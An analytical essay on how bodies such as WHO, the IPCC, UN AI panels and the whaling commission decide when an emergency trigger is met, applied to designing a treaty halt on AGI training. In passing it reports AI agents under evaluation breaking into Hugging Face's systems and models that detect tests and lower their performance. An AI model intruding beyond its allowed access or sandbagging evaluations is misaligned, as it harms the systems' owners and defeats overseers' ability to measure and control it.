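Mpox, then called monkeypox, began spreading in 2022 through countries that had rarely seen it. Fortune (2022) reports that the committee voted 11 to 3 against a declaration in June. Tedros described this advice as a consensus, although three members had disagreed. Within a month the outbreak grew from about 3,000 cases in 47 countries to more than 16,000 in 75 countries and territories, with five deaths.

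The committee then met for seven hours and still did not agree. Opponents of a declaration noted that most cases were mild and that they were concentrated among men who have sex with men, and some feared that declaring an emergency would increase stigma. The definition mentions neither severity nor stigma. EATG's *WHO chief declares monkeypox an international emergency* reports that Lawrence Gostin, a health lawyer at Georgetown University, said it was "crystal clear" that the outbreak met the criteria and found the result baffling.

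Tedros declared the emergency anyway. In his statement (WHO, 2022), he went through the factors he had to consider under Article 12: the information from countries, the criteria in the definition, the committee's advice, the scientific evidence, and the risks to health and international traffic. He judged the global risk moderate but held that the outbreak met the definition. According to DW's *Monkeypox* (2022), no head of the agency had previously declared an emergency without the committee's agreement.

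Neither side was plainly wrong. By the time Tedros ended the emergency in May 2023, the disease had spread widely, with more than 87,000 reported cases, but countries had reported only 140 deaths. If the Regulations had required a majority of the committee to agree, the nine-to-six vote against would have prevented the declaration.

### How consistently committees used the criteria

Two studies of the committees' published statements suggest that these cases are part of a wider pattern. Mullen, Potter and colleagues (2020), in *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees and Public Health Emergency of International Concern Designations*, examined 66 statements about nine events, recording which parts of the definition the committee used to justify its advice and how it explained them. They found that committees often interpreted the criteria vaguely, applied them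 inconsistently, and failed to say which ones an event had met.

Hemmat, Amri and Eisenkraft Klein (2025) extended this work to 101 statements in *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic* ("PHEIC" is the acronym for the emergency). They too recommended a standard interpretation of the criteria and clearer communication, so the meaning of the criteria was evidently still unsettled after five more years of practice.

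Gostin, who criticized the mpox decision, also co-wrote the 2020 study. Both studies rely on what committees published, and members may have reasoned more consistently in private than in their statements. But states can only check published reasons. If an AI committee certified one model as general but not another, without saying which part of the definition made the difference, competitors of the second model's developer would have good reason to be suspicious.

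### The 2009 influenza dispute

In 2009, critics accused WHO of changing a definition so that it could declare a pandemic. WHO used two alert systems that year. Chan declared an emergency under the Regulations on 25 April, soon after laboratories identified a new H1N1 influenza virus in Mexico and the United States. WHO's influenza planning guidance, which was not part of the Regulations, had a six-phase scale in which phase 6 meant a pandemic. Chan declared phase 6 on 11 June, when 74 countries had reported 28,774 cases and 144 deaths.

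When WHO declared a pandemic, contracts that several European governments had signed with vaccine manufacturers took effect. France ordered 94 million doses and vaccinated only about 8% of its population. Vaccine makers therefore gained from an early declaration, whereas AI developers would usually lose from an early halt, but both have a financial stake in whether a technical term applies.

Until early May 2009, WHO's web page on pandemic preparedness said that an influenza pandemic involves epidemics worldwide "with enormous numbers of deaths and illness". A CNN reporter asked how this fitted an outbreak that looked mild. WHO removed the phrase, and a spokeswoman said the wording had been a mistake and was too frightening. Five weeks later, WHO declared a pandemic, although the outbreak did not fit the old description.

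Wolfgang Wodarg, a German doctor, was a member of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, which brings together national legislators from across Europe. In December 2009 he proposed an inquiry under the heading "Faked Pandemics", alleging that drug companies had influenced scientists and health agencies to sell vaccines. The assembly's health committee held hearings and in June 2010 adopted a report by Paul Flynn, a British member of parliament. Flynn criticised the altered description, the waste of public money and the secrecy of the decision. WHO had refused to name the members of its Emergency Committee, so outsiders could not check their financial interests.

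That month *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"*, an investigation by Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter for the medical journal BMJ, showed that scientists who had helped write WHO's pandemic guidance years earlier had done paid work for companies that stood to profit from it. WHO had not published those interests with the guidance. Neither Cohen and Carter nor Flynn showed that a company had requested the change to the web page or influenced the June decision.

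WHO replied that the phrase had never been part of the formal definition. That is true of the rules Chan applied. Under WHO's 2009 guidance, phase 6 required sustained community outbreaks in at least two countries of one WHO region and at least one country of another, and its definition did not mention severity. WHO began revising the guidance in 2007 and finished in February 2009, before anyone had detected the virus. The 2005 plan had no severity requirement for phase 6 either, though the 1999 plan had referred to serious illness and death. Chan also denied that commercial interests had entered her decision "for one second".

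However, WHO's reply was partly inaccurate. It said the phrase had been on its website for some months, but Peter Doshi, in *The elusive definition of pandemic influenza* (2011), found that it had been there for more than six years and matched descriptions in other WHO documents. He also noted that WHO had set out phases and descriptions but had never formally defined a pandemic, although both sides argued as if it had.

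A review committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg, president of the US Institute of Medicine, reported in May 2011. It found no evidence of malfeasance and said no critic had produced direct evidence that commercial interests had influenced the decision. But it faulted WHO for describing pandemics inconsistently, having no usable measure of severity, and being slow to admit its part in the confusion. It also thought that keeping the names of Emergency Committee members secret had fed the suspicion that secrecy was meant to avoid. WHO has since published the names. The Regulations required Chan to appoint the committee that reviewed her conduct, so sceptics need not treat its report as final. Its criticisms suggest, however, that it was not simply protecting her.

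The critics showed that WHO had changed a public description during the outbreak, misreported its history and hidden relevant interests, but WHO showed that the formal test had not changed in response to the virus. Nobody has shown how far paid advisers influenced the guidance before 2009, and better disclosure rules would have made this easier to determine.

Britain, Japan and other governments urged WHO to weigh severity before it moved to phase 6, at the May 2009 World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's members. WHO officials agreed to look for signs of greater harm, although the written test covered only geographical spread. So the strongest evidence that anyone tried to change the test during the outbreak concerns governments that wanted to delay the declaration.

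The old phrase would have been a poor trigger anyway. Laboratories eventually confirmed about 18,500 deaths, but Fatimah Dawood and colleagues (2012) later modelled the pandemic's first year and estimated about 284,500. No official could have known in June 2009 whether the deaths would be "enormous", even with an agreed number for the word. Chan could check how far the virus had spread, but spread, like a FLOP count, is not a reliable guide to future harm.

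### The pandemic emergency and the states outside it

The Health Assembly adopted the most recent amendments to the Regulations on 1 June 2024. The amendments added a higher tier, the "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that meets the existing definition and further conditions. The disease must do, or be at high risk of doing, each of three things: spread widely across several states, overwhelm their health systems, and cause substantial social or economic disruption. It must also require rapid international action involving whole governments and societies. Because high risk is enough for the first three conditions, the Director-General can act before hospitals fill up. An AI treaty could similarly let an official act on evidence that a model was about to meet the trigger.

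The amendments attach few consequences to the new tier. Most duties that mention it also apply to an ordinary emergency, and temporary recommendations remain non-binding. But other agreements can attach consequences to a declaration, as vaccine contracts did in 2009. Once in force, the separate Pandemic Agreement of 2025 would give WHO access to a share of manufacturers' production during a pandemic emergency.

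The negotiators did not add a lower tier, although reviewers of the 2014 Ebola response had suggested an intermediate alert and drafts of the amendments contained an early warning. An AI treaty might need a lower tier more than the health regulations do, because a committee unwilling to start a halt might still agree that a model was close enough to the threshold to justify further testing.

The amendments also leave much of the assessment to the Director-General, who makes the decision. WHO's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)*, the resolution that adopted them, directs the Director-General to develop a risk assessment method for these decisions and review it regularly in consultation with member states. The method can therefore change without a vote on the definition, as a harness could change under an AI trigger.

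Amending the regulations took much longer than declaring an emergency does. WHO spent the summer of 2024 checking the six language versions and notified states on 19 September. The amendments took effect a year later, more than 15 months after adoption, which was slightly longer than the ozone parties needed from proposal to effect in 1995. States had ten months from the notice to reject the changes or enter reservations, and any state that did neither was bound by them.

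The United States rejected the amendments to the International Health Regulations on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline. Italy and Israel also rejected them. Congressional Research Service's *International Health Regulations Amendments* quotes the State Department praising the same text in June 2024 for maintaining "full respect for sovereignty". The administration then changed, and the new one objected on grounds of sovereignty.

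The 2024 changes could not take effect before 19 September 2026 for Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia, which had rejected an earlier amendment that shortened the deadlines. For a year, WHO could therefore declare a pandemic emergency even though the Regulations that applied to those four states did not yet include that category. Health officials can work around such gaps because the resulting advice is not binding, but the parties to a binding halt could not.

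### Declaring before the committee meets

On 17 May 2026, Tedros declared an emergency over Bundibugyo virus in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. This species of Ebola virus had no approved vaccine or treatment. Tedros had consulted both countries' health ministers but had not yet convened a committee. In remarks that WHO (2026) published three days later, he acknowledged that no Director-General had declared an emergency before convening a committee, although Article 12 had always allowed this when the affected states agreed.

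WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives Tedros's reasons under each part of the definition, the kind of reasoning that the studies had found missing from earlier statements. The Congolese province of Ituri had reported eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. Eight of the first 13 samples were positive, which suggested a much larger outbreak than the confirmed count. Two travellers had tested positive in Kampala, Uganda's capital, so the disease had crossed a border. Tedros concluded that the event was an emergency but did not meet the criteria for the new pandemic tier.

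WHO soon had to correct the statement. The statement had listed a confirmed case in Kinshasa, the Congolese capital, but a second test was negative. The Kampala cases still met the requirement of international spread, so the conclusion did not change. An AI certification might have no such margin if it depended on one benchmark score a little above the threshold. A single scoring error could then invalidate it after the company had stopped training.

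The committee met on 19 May and agreed on both points. In August and November it advised that the emergency should continue. By 17 November, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), the country had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, more than three times as many cases as in the epidemic of 2018–20. Tedros was right about the danger. It is much harder to tell whether the early declaration slowed the disease, because insecurity in the affected provinces limited the response.

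### One official's verdict on an industry

A single decision-maker would help an AI treaty mainly when its experts disagree, as they already do about GPT-6 Astra. If the treaty required a majority, training would continue whenever most of the experts doubted that a halt was warranted. An official can decide despite the split and must answer for the decision by name, whereas the 11 committee members who opposed declaring an mpox emergency in June 2022 voted in a closed meeting.

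The Director-General's accountability is rather limited, though. The Health Assembly elects the Director-General for five years, with one possible re-election, and the Regulations provide no court appeal against a declaration. Tedros overruled the committee two months after winning his second and last term in May 2022. In January 2020, when he accepted the divided committee's advice to wait, he could still stand for re-election. Two decisions are too few to show that elections made the difference, and the evidence differed between the two outbreaks. But an AI official seeking re-election by governments whose companies might have to stop would face an obvious conflict of interest.

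Another weakness is reliance on the affected parties for information. In 2014, WHO staff feared offending governments that they depended on for access to patients and data. An official certifying an AI system would need access to the developer's model, and probably its training records. The developer and its government would know this, and would have the most reason to delay access just before a finding against them. A requirement to consult the affected state, like Article 12's, would also warn them that a finding might be coming.

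Errors would also do much more harm with an AI halt. A mistaken health emergency wastes money and may lead to needless travel restrictions, but states can ignore the advice, whereas a halt would bind them. Making the halt short and provisional would reduce the harm from a false alarm, and the MIRI drafts similarly limit the Director-General's emergency changes to 30 days. This would not help if the official was too cautious to impose a halt at all.

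A halt also depends far more on its most powerful members than a WHO emergency declaration does. The United States left WHO in January 2026, and four months later Tedros could still declare an Ebola emergency and advise the remaining members. If the United States left an AI treaty after a finding against an American laboratory, that laboratory could resume training, and China would have little reason to keep its own companies from training. An official deciding whether an American model met the trigger would know this, and could be very tempted to conclude that the evidence was not quite strong enough.

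## Reaching scientific consensus: the IPCC and the new AI panels

A treaty could require a large group of scientists to agree on whether a system is general, rather than rely on one official whom powerful governments can pressure. Governments have assessed climate science in roughly this way since 1988, when they set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IPCC had 195 member states when it finished its latest assessment in 2023. Member states recruit scientists to review published research and then approve the main findings themselves.

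### From a draft to an approved finding

Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), governments first agree on a report's outline. Governments and observer organisations nominate candidates, and an elected bureau selects the authors. The bureau must aim for a range of scientific views, and author teams should normally include at least two people from developing countries.

Outside experts normally have eight weeks to comment on the first draft of an IPCC report. Governments and experts then review a second draft for at least eight weeks, and governments get at least eight more weeks to review the summary. If competing views have significant scientific support, the authors must describe them and give the arguments for each. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies. The 2021 volume on physical science had 234 authors, who dealt with more than 78,000 comments.

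IPCC authors grade their findings in fixed terms. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "extremely likely" at least 95%. A separate scale, from very low to very high confidence, reflects how strong the evidence is and how far the studies agree. Readers can follow a finding from one assessment to the next. The IPCC judged it "likely" in 2001 that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming, and "very likely" in 2007. In 2013 it called human influence "extremely likely" to be the main cause.

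An AI panel could use the same scale, but the treaty would have to specify how probable a finding must be to trigger a halt. If it required "very likely", a panel that saw an 80% chance that a system was general would have to let training continue. Negotiators who feared a disaster might reasonably accept less certainty than scientists usually want before publishing a claim.

Governments are involved again at the end, when they "accept" the full report without debating each sentence but "approve" the summary for policymakers line by line, with its authors in the room, according to an IPCC fact sheet (2024). The authors decide whether a proposed change is consistent with the full report. Hughes (2024) observes in *The Politics of Approval* that this limits what delegates can do to the text but does not always stop sentences from becoming vaguer or being removed.

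### Evidence without a trigger

The IPCC assesses evidence and does not set legal limits. The 1992 UN climate convention commits its parties to preventing "dangerous" human interference with the climate, but does not define the word. In its 2001 synthesis report, the IPCC explained that science can inform a decision about what is dangerous, but that the decision is a value judgement for politics. The parties did not formally adopt a limit of 2 °C until 2010. In Paris in 2015 they added the aim of 1.5 °C and asked the IPCC for a report on it. Few scientists had studied that figure before then, according to Hughes, so much of the research on it came after the political choice.

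The IPCC nevertheless affects how people interpret the limit. The Paris Agreement does not say over how many years to average warming, and 2024 alone was about 1.55 °C warmer than the late nineteenth century. The IPCC's 2021 assessment uses 20-year averages and dates the crossing of the limit to the middle of the period. Richard Betts and colleagues at Britain's Met Office pointed out in 2023 that the world might therefore recognise the crossing about ten years late. Averaging makes sense for temperature because it varies from year to year, but a similar delay would defeat the purpose of an AI halt.

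States also control when new scientific figures take legal effect. Under rules from 2018, parties to the Paris Agreement use the global warming potentials in the IPCC's fifth assessment. The IPCC published newer values in 2021, but countries keep using the old ones until the parties agree to switch. Under a generality treaty, experts could similarly publish a better test whenever they had one, and the parties would decide when it applied.

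### Seven years against six months

The IPCC's sixth assessment cycle ran from the election of its leaders in October 2015 to the final synthesis in March 2023, almost seven and a half years. The physical-science volume alone took its authors about three years. The special report on 1.5 °C was meant to be quick, but it appeared almost three years after the request.

AI benchmark scores change much faster. The first report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) notes that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 difficult questions, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. Under IPCC rules, the three review periods normally take at least 22 weeks in total. The 2026 jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores took six months, only about a month longer. A panel that followed IPCC procedure could still be reviewing a draft about one generation of systems when developers released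 the next.

Some of the IPCC's slowness comes from its member governments. They met four times between January 2024 and October 2025 without agreeing on a timetable for the next assessment, partly because some wanted the reports in time for a 2028 review of climate policy and others did not. Leaving governments out would save time, but their involvement is why states find the reports hard to dismiss.

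### Charts that governments removed

In April 2014, governments met in Berlin to approve the summary of the IPCC's volume on cutting emissions. The draft charted emissions by country income group and showed rapid growth among upper-middle-income countries, which included China. Several developing countries objected. The 1992 climate convention puts heavier duties on a fixed list of developed countries, and a new classification might have been used to argue for new duties at the Paris talks the following year. The governments removed the charts from the summary, but the data stayed in the full report.

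Robert Stavins, an economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained publicly that governments had removed almost three-quarters of the text in his section of the summary, and that one or two countries had sometimes been enough to force a deletion. Under the formal rules, Hughes reports, governments that cannot reach consensus explain their differing views and can have them recorded. But delegates who have to finish a summary within a week can save time by deleting a disputed sentence.

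Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha, who also wrote for the volume, questioned the idea that politicians had simply suppressed facts. In *Political Implications of Data Presentation* (2014), they argued that sorting countries by income was not neutral either. Even if every number in the charts were correct, readers would still infer from the grouping who ought to act. An AI panel would face the same difficulty in choosing and weighting the tasks in a test.

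According to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*, governments also weakened the 2023 synthesis summary during approval, among them the United States, China and Saudi Arabia.

The IPCC replies that line-by-line discussion makes the summary clearer, and that endorsement by governments supports a report's authority. The second claim is stronger, because once Saudi Arabia and Germany have both approved a sentence, neither can easily call it the opinion of a few activists. But approving a report does not keep a government in the IPCC. The United States approved the summaries of the sixth assessment, and in January 2026 President Trump ordered the country's withdrawal.

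A deletion would do much more damage in a certification than in the 2014 report, whose readers could still find the missing charts in the full volume. If a government could delete the sentence certifying an AI system as general, the halt would not start, no matter how much evidence the chapters still contained.

### Erring on the side of least drama

Scientists may also weaken their findings without pressure from governments. Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argue in *Climate Change Prediction: Erring on the Side of Least Drama?* (2013) that climate scientists have tended to underestimate how fast and how severely the climate would change. They cite sea level, which rose about 3.3 mm a year between 1993 and 2006, while the IPCC's central projection had been below 2 mm. They attribute the tendency to professional norms such as restraint and scepticism, which lead scientists to demand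 more evidence for an alarming claim than for a mild one.

The IPCC has also overstated risks. Its 2007 assessment claimed that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a claim it withdrew in 2010. But that error was confined to one badly sourced passage, while Brysse and colleagues were describing a general habit. Their examples make the habit plausible but cannot show how strong it is, because a different selection of predictions might have given a different balance.

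"This system has reached human-level general intelligence" is about as dramatic a claim as a scientist could sign. If AI researchers also tend to avoid dramatic claims, they will certify late. That would be less safe, because training would continue while a panel waited for stronger evidence. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad well before many experts had predicted. But some researchers called chatbots AGI in 2023, so the profession does not always err on the side of caution.

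### Two panels for AI

AI now has two international scientific assessments, and governments do not approve the text of either line by line.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Summit of governments at Bletchley Park, November 2023 | General Assembly resolution, August 2025 |
| Authors | More than 100 experts for the 2026 edition | 40 members with three-year terms |
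| Role of governments | Nominate an advisory panel that comments on drafts | Appoint the members through the General Assembly |
| Disagreement | The text describes where experts differ | Members broadly agree, but need not endorse every point |
| Output so far | Full reports in January 2025 and February 2026, with shorter updates between them | Preliminary report in July 2026 and a brief in September |

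Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. The panel also cites the 2026 edition of the report as evidence, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than agreement between separate groups would be.

Governments at Bletchley commissioned the International AI Safety Report as a shared summary of what advanced AI can do and what risks it poses. The writers have the final say over its content. They finished the first full edition on 5 December 2024. Later that month, OpenAI announced much higher scores for a new model, o3, on several difficult tests, and Bengio had to add a note about them before publication in January. The team then began issuing "key updates", two of them in late 2025, because a yearly report could not keep up. Frequent updates work well for a report meant to inform people, but if a treaty gave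 the findings legal effect, each update could change the trigger for a halt.

The UN panel has a more formal basis. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set it up with 40 members who serve in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General holds an open call and proposes a list, and the General Assembly appoints the members. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, but the United States later objected to how the UN chose the members. The Inquirer reports that the UN chose them from more than 2,600 candidates, and quotes an American diplomat as saying her country would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies".

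The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and presented it in Geneva the following week at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual UN meeting where governments and others discuss AI but take no binding decisions. A fuller report is due before the second Dialogue, which the panel's *Preliminary Report* web page dates to May 2027. According to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), the other co-chair, the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, described the approach as deliberately cautious, with findings included only if they had broad scientific consensus.

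Some evidence suggests that this caution affected which subjects the panel wanted to discuss. Slides from May 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2026), quote Bengio as saying that the panel had no working group on AGI and that members had resisted including more hypothetical risks. The resistance came from ordinary academics as well as members with industry ties. Bengio expected the report to mention deception by AI systems but not a possible loss of human control. The quotation is second-hand. The published report does discuss loss of control, so the cautious members did not get their way completely.

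The risk became less hypothetical in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About ten weeks later, on 21 September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced a brief on the incident. The panel could work this fast because its findings need no UN review or approval, but for the same reason no government has committed itself to them.

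A panel can be independent of governments without being independent of industry. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reports that the panel has close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. These ties do not prove that anyone slanted a finding. But the resolution only requires members to disclose conflicts of interest, and does not automatically exclude people who have them. It also encourages companies and foundations to fund the panel, provided that the contributions are public. These rules may be adequate for an advisory body, but they would be too weak for one whose verdict could stop a company's training.

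### No mandate to certify

Neither body can certify AGI or set a binding definition of it. The 2025 International AI Safety Report notes that AGI has no universal definition and analyses "general-purpose AI" instead. The UN panel's July report does much the same, and its explanation of AI mentions AGI and superintelligence without defining them.

The UN panel could compare definitions of AGI in a future report, since its task is "synthesizing and analysing existing research". But its reports must be "non-prescriptive", and the resolution gives it no right to test a company's model. UN India's *AI explained* describes the panel's role as "scientific rather than regulatory".

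States could expand that role, and the panel has written that it is ready to take on new tasks they give it. But expanding the role would not be enough. The resolution limits the panel to non-military AI, so a government could exempt its most advanced system by calling it a defence project. The General Assembly will also review the panel's mandate at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, and a certifier that governments could close down so soon would be in a weak position to rule against them.

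The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025) describes a separate expert group's proposals for a global observatory to track AGI research and a new system to certify AGI as safe. The certification system would not serve as a generality trigger, because inspectors would certify that an AGI system was secure and trustworthy, and somebody would still have to decide which systems were AGI. Glenn, who chaired the group, describes an early stage of AGI that some people believe has already arrived.

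### Facts that experts can settle

Experts will probably agree on some parts of a generality test but not others. They can agree on GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, and probably on whether customers will normally use the model with software that preserves its reasoning. They may still disagree about whether that software is part of "the system", and about whether a model that is brilliant at puzzles but has poor long-term memory is general.

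A panel that needed consensus on the last two questions would probably drop the disputed sentence, as governments did in Berlin, or make it so vague that everyone could sign. All 40 members might accept "Some systems now show significant generality in certain settings", but a company could not use that sentence to determine whether it had to stop.

The parties could make the panel's job easier by choosing the definition themselves. If the treaty specified the tasks, the human comparison group, the permitted software and the pass mark, the panel would only have to judge how likely it is that a particular system meets that definition. The IPCC does something similar with 1.5 °C. Researchers who think the definition is foolish could still agree that a system satisfies it.

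Scientists can agree on the facts and still be wrong if they all examine the same selective data. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share, and that some models may detect a test and lower their performance. Agreement among forty scientists would be much better evidence if several of them had tested the model separately.

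### When a few members can block

Full consensus becomes harder to reach as a group grows, even if everyone is honest. If each of 40 experts independently has a 95% chance of accepting a correct finding, the chance that all 40 accept it is only about 13% (0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13). Real experts influence each other, which makes unanimity more likely than that. But some may also have a reason to refuse. The UN panel has two American and two Chinese members, and either pair could come under pressure at home to reject a finding against a domestic company.

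The result depends just as much on what happens when the experts fail to agree. With 40 members, two-thirds means 27:

| Rule | 30 think the system is general, 10 do not | 20 and 20 | 10 think it is general, 30 do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| All must agree to start the halt | Training continues | Training continues | Training continues |
| Two-thirds must agree to start it | Halt | Training continues | Training continues |
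| Two-thirds must agree to let training continue | Halt | Halt | Training continues |
| All must agree to let training continue | Halt | Halt | Halt |

The first rule lets one sceptic prevent a halt that 39 colleagues support, while the last lets one worried member impose a halt that 39 oppose, which would give a state with a lagging industry a reason to seek out such a member. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence also puts the burden on those who want to continue, since it would keep a ban in place until there was broad scientific consensus on safety. Either of the two-thirds rules looks better than unanimity for certification. I favour the one that requires two-thirds to let training continue, but only after a system has failed an agreed screening test. Otherwise a divided panel could stop a company whose model was far from general.

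The UN panel's "broad consensus" standard prevents any one member from blocking agreement, but the panel's July report gives no number for it. That does little harm in a non-binding report, but in a certification, the company's lawyers would immediately ask how many members had agreed and whether 28 out of 40 was broad enough.

Even after a treaty removes the veto over rulings, a veto over appointing judges can stall them, as has happened in world trade law. Before 1995, a country that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling, because adopting it required a consensus of all parties to the trade agreement. The World Trade Organization reversed the rule, so a ruling now stands unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. But appointing appeal judges still required consensus. The United States blocked new appointments, and by December 2019 too few judges remained to hear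 an appeal. Since then, a losing country has been able to stall a ruling by appealing it. If an AI treaty let two-thirds of a panel certify a system but required every government to approve new panel members, a government that expected to lose could block appointments until the panel could no longer meet.

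## Deciding when a halt may end

Governments that failed to prevent a halt can try to end it early, and those that wanted it can try to make it permanent. Both will argue over the condition for lifting the halt, which the parties can change as easily as the condition for starting it. For example, states suspended commercial whaling in the 1980s and promised to reconsider on scientific advice, but they have never agreed that it may resume.

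### A pause with a review date

The 1946 whaling convention created the International Whaling Commission, in which each member state has one vote. The Commission sets catch limits in the Schedule, an attachment to the convention, and needs three-quarters of the votes cast to change the Schedule. Such changes must also be based on scientific findings, as Donovan and Hammond point out in *Scientific Committee Handbook*.

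In 1972, when the Commission had 14 members, it rejected a proposal for a ten-year moratorium. Many states without whaling fleets then joined, and 37 members attended the 1982 meeting. They voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set every commercial catch limit at zero from the 1985/86 season. The proposal needed 24 votes to pass.

The International Whaling Commission's *Statement issued at the conclusion of the special Commissioners' meeting* (2002) gives two reasons for the vote. Scientific uncertainty had made it hard to agree on safe limits, and members disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable at all. The majority therefore included some governments that wanted better data and others that wanted no whaling.

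The California Coastal Commission (2010) quotes paragraph 10(e) of the Schedule, in which the whaling commission promised to keep the zero limits under review "based upon the best scientific advice". By 1990 at the latest, the commission would carry out a comprehensive assessment of the ban's effects on whale stocks and "consider modification" of the ban. The clause did not specify what finding would allow whaling to resume, and it had no expiry date.

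Any catch limit above zero would need another three-quarters vote. Whaling states could block a ban before 1982 with just over a quarter of the votes, and afterwards their opponents could keep the ban in place with the same share.

### The scientists' rule

The Commission's Scientific Committee spent more than eight years developing the Revised Management Procedure, which calculates safe catches from past catch records and surveys of whale numbers. Earlier methods had failed partly because the data were poor, so the scientists designed this one to allow explicitly for uncertainty, as Hammond and Donovan (2024) explain in *The Revised Management Procedure Of The International Whaling Commission*.

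According to The Independent's *Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'*, the main thresholds were 54% and 70% of a whale population's size before whaling began. Nobody could hunt a population that had fallen below 54%, and quotas had to let populations grow to more than 70%.

In July 1992 the Commission accepted a draft of the procedure, and the Los Angeles Times' *World Ban on Whaling to Continue* (1992) reported that the ban might end as early as the following April. But in Kyoto in May 1993 the Commission declined to adopt the procedure, although its committee of about 100 scientists had unanimously recommended it. Philip Hammond, the British whale biologist who chaired the committee, resigned. He said the reasons were political, and asked in his letter what the committee was for if the Commission treated its unanimous recommendations "with contempt".

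A year later the Commission accepted the procedure but kept the ban. The International Whaling Commission's *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994) describes the procedure as the "main scientific component" of a wider scheme. It bars whalers from using the procedure until members agree on the rest, including inspection and a way to keep total catches within the limits, and write everything into the Schedule, which they have never done.

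### Moved goalposts or proper conditions?

Hammond's complaint supports the view that the Commission changed its requirements for ending the pause after a key one had been met. Members had justified the pause partly by the lack of a safe way to set catches, and when the scientists supplied one, the list of other conditions grew. By 2001, negotiators were discussing ship tracking, a DNA register of every whale killed, checks on whale products in the market, and who would pay for these measures. In 2002 they also discussed animal-welfare data and restrictions on where ships could hunt.

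Some of the governments setting these conditions were unlikely to accept whaling even if whalers met them. The UK Government's *The International Whaling Commission* states opposition to all whaling except limited hunting by aboriginal communities, yet Britain proposed welfare conditions during the talks. Wildlife and Countryside Link (2024), a coalition of British conservation groups, urged the government to keep rejecting attempts even to restart the negotiations. If enough members took that advice, the Commission would never finish writing its conditions, so whalers could never meet them.

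But paragraph 10(e) required the Commission only to "consider" a change. Hammond said that adopting his committee's procedure would not commit members to ending the moratorium, and that they would first have to debate humane killing and international observers. These conditions had been raised before the scientists finished. Hansard's *International Whaling Commission* records that John Gummer, the British minister responsible, asked for healthy stocks, agreed inspection and humane killing in July 1992, ten months before the Kyoto meeting.

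Members also had a strong practical reason to insist on inspection. By the time of the 1994 resolution, they knew that the Soviet Union had significantly under-reported its catches, including substantial numbers of blue, humpback and right whales. False records would distort the procedure's calculations, and without inspection whalers could exceed their quotas undetected.

Taylor argued in a letter to The Independent, *Politics and science in the whaling debate*, that adopting the whaling procedure would have been as political as rejecting it. He thought that outside scientists could hardly follow it and that nobody beyond the committee that wrote it had established its safety. His objection to a unanimous committee also applies to AI, because a small group of specialists can agree on a method that few others can check.

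The case for inspection is strong. The ethical objection is also legitimate, since biologists have no special authority on whether killing whales is acceptable. But no inspection scheme can satisfy a government that opposes whaling on principle, and the Commission never separated the demand for inspection from the ethical objection. It could have promised to reopen hunting of healthy stocks once inspectors were in place, or openly adopted a permanent ban. Instead, its members spent years negotiating conditions that some of them did not want met.

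In *Dealing in Whales*, Holt also blames the delay on "essentially political reasons", meaning the members' failure to agree on enforcement. *Another close call* reports that in 2006 members voted 33 to 32 for a resolution that called the moratorium "no longer necessary". The resolution could not lift the ban; doing so would have taken 49 of the 65 votes cast.

### Objecting, leaving and coming back

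A government can exempt itself from a change to the Schedule by objecting within 90 days, and an objection gives other governments more time to object. The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention* lists objections to the moratorium from Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union. Peru withdrew its objection in 1983. Japan withdrew in stages in 1987 and 1988, after the United States had threatened its access to American fishing grounds. Norway and Russia have kept their objections, so the moratorium does not bind them.

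Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993 and allowed its whalers to catch 296 minke whales that year, 160 for sale and 136 for research. It later set quotas using the International Whaling Commission's own procedure, but lowered the long-term target from 72% of the original population to 60%. The Commission could only ask Norway to stop. In a 1998 resolution, the Commission noted that it had already asked three times and that Norway had raised its quota again.

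Iceland had not objected in 1982, so it had no exemption. It left the Commission in 1992 and returned ten years later with a reservation stating that it did not accept paragraph 10(e). The Dutch Treaty Database records protests from several members, and Mexico refused to treat Iceland as a party. Iceland nevertheless resumed commercial whaling in 2006.

Japan continued hunting under permits for scientific research, which the convention allows, and sold the meat. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify as research. In 2018 the Commission voted 41 to 27 against a Japanese proposal to reopen commercial whaling. Japan left the following June. It has stopped hunting in the Antarctic and now hunts commercially in its own waters. The Animal Welfare Institute (2018), a campaign group, counted 38,539 whales killed by Norway, Iceland and Japan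 between 1986 and 2018.

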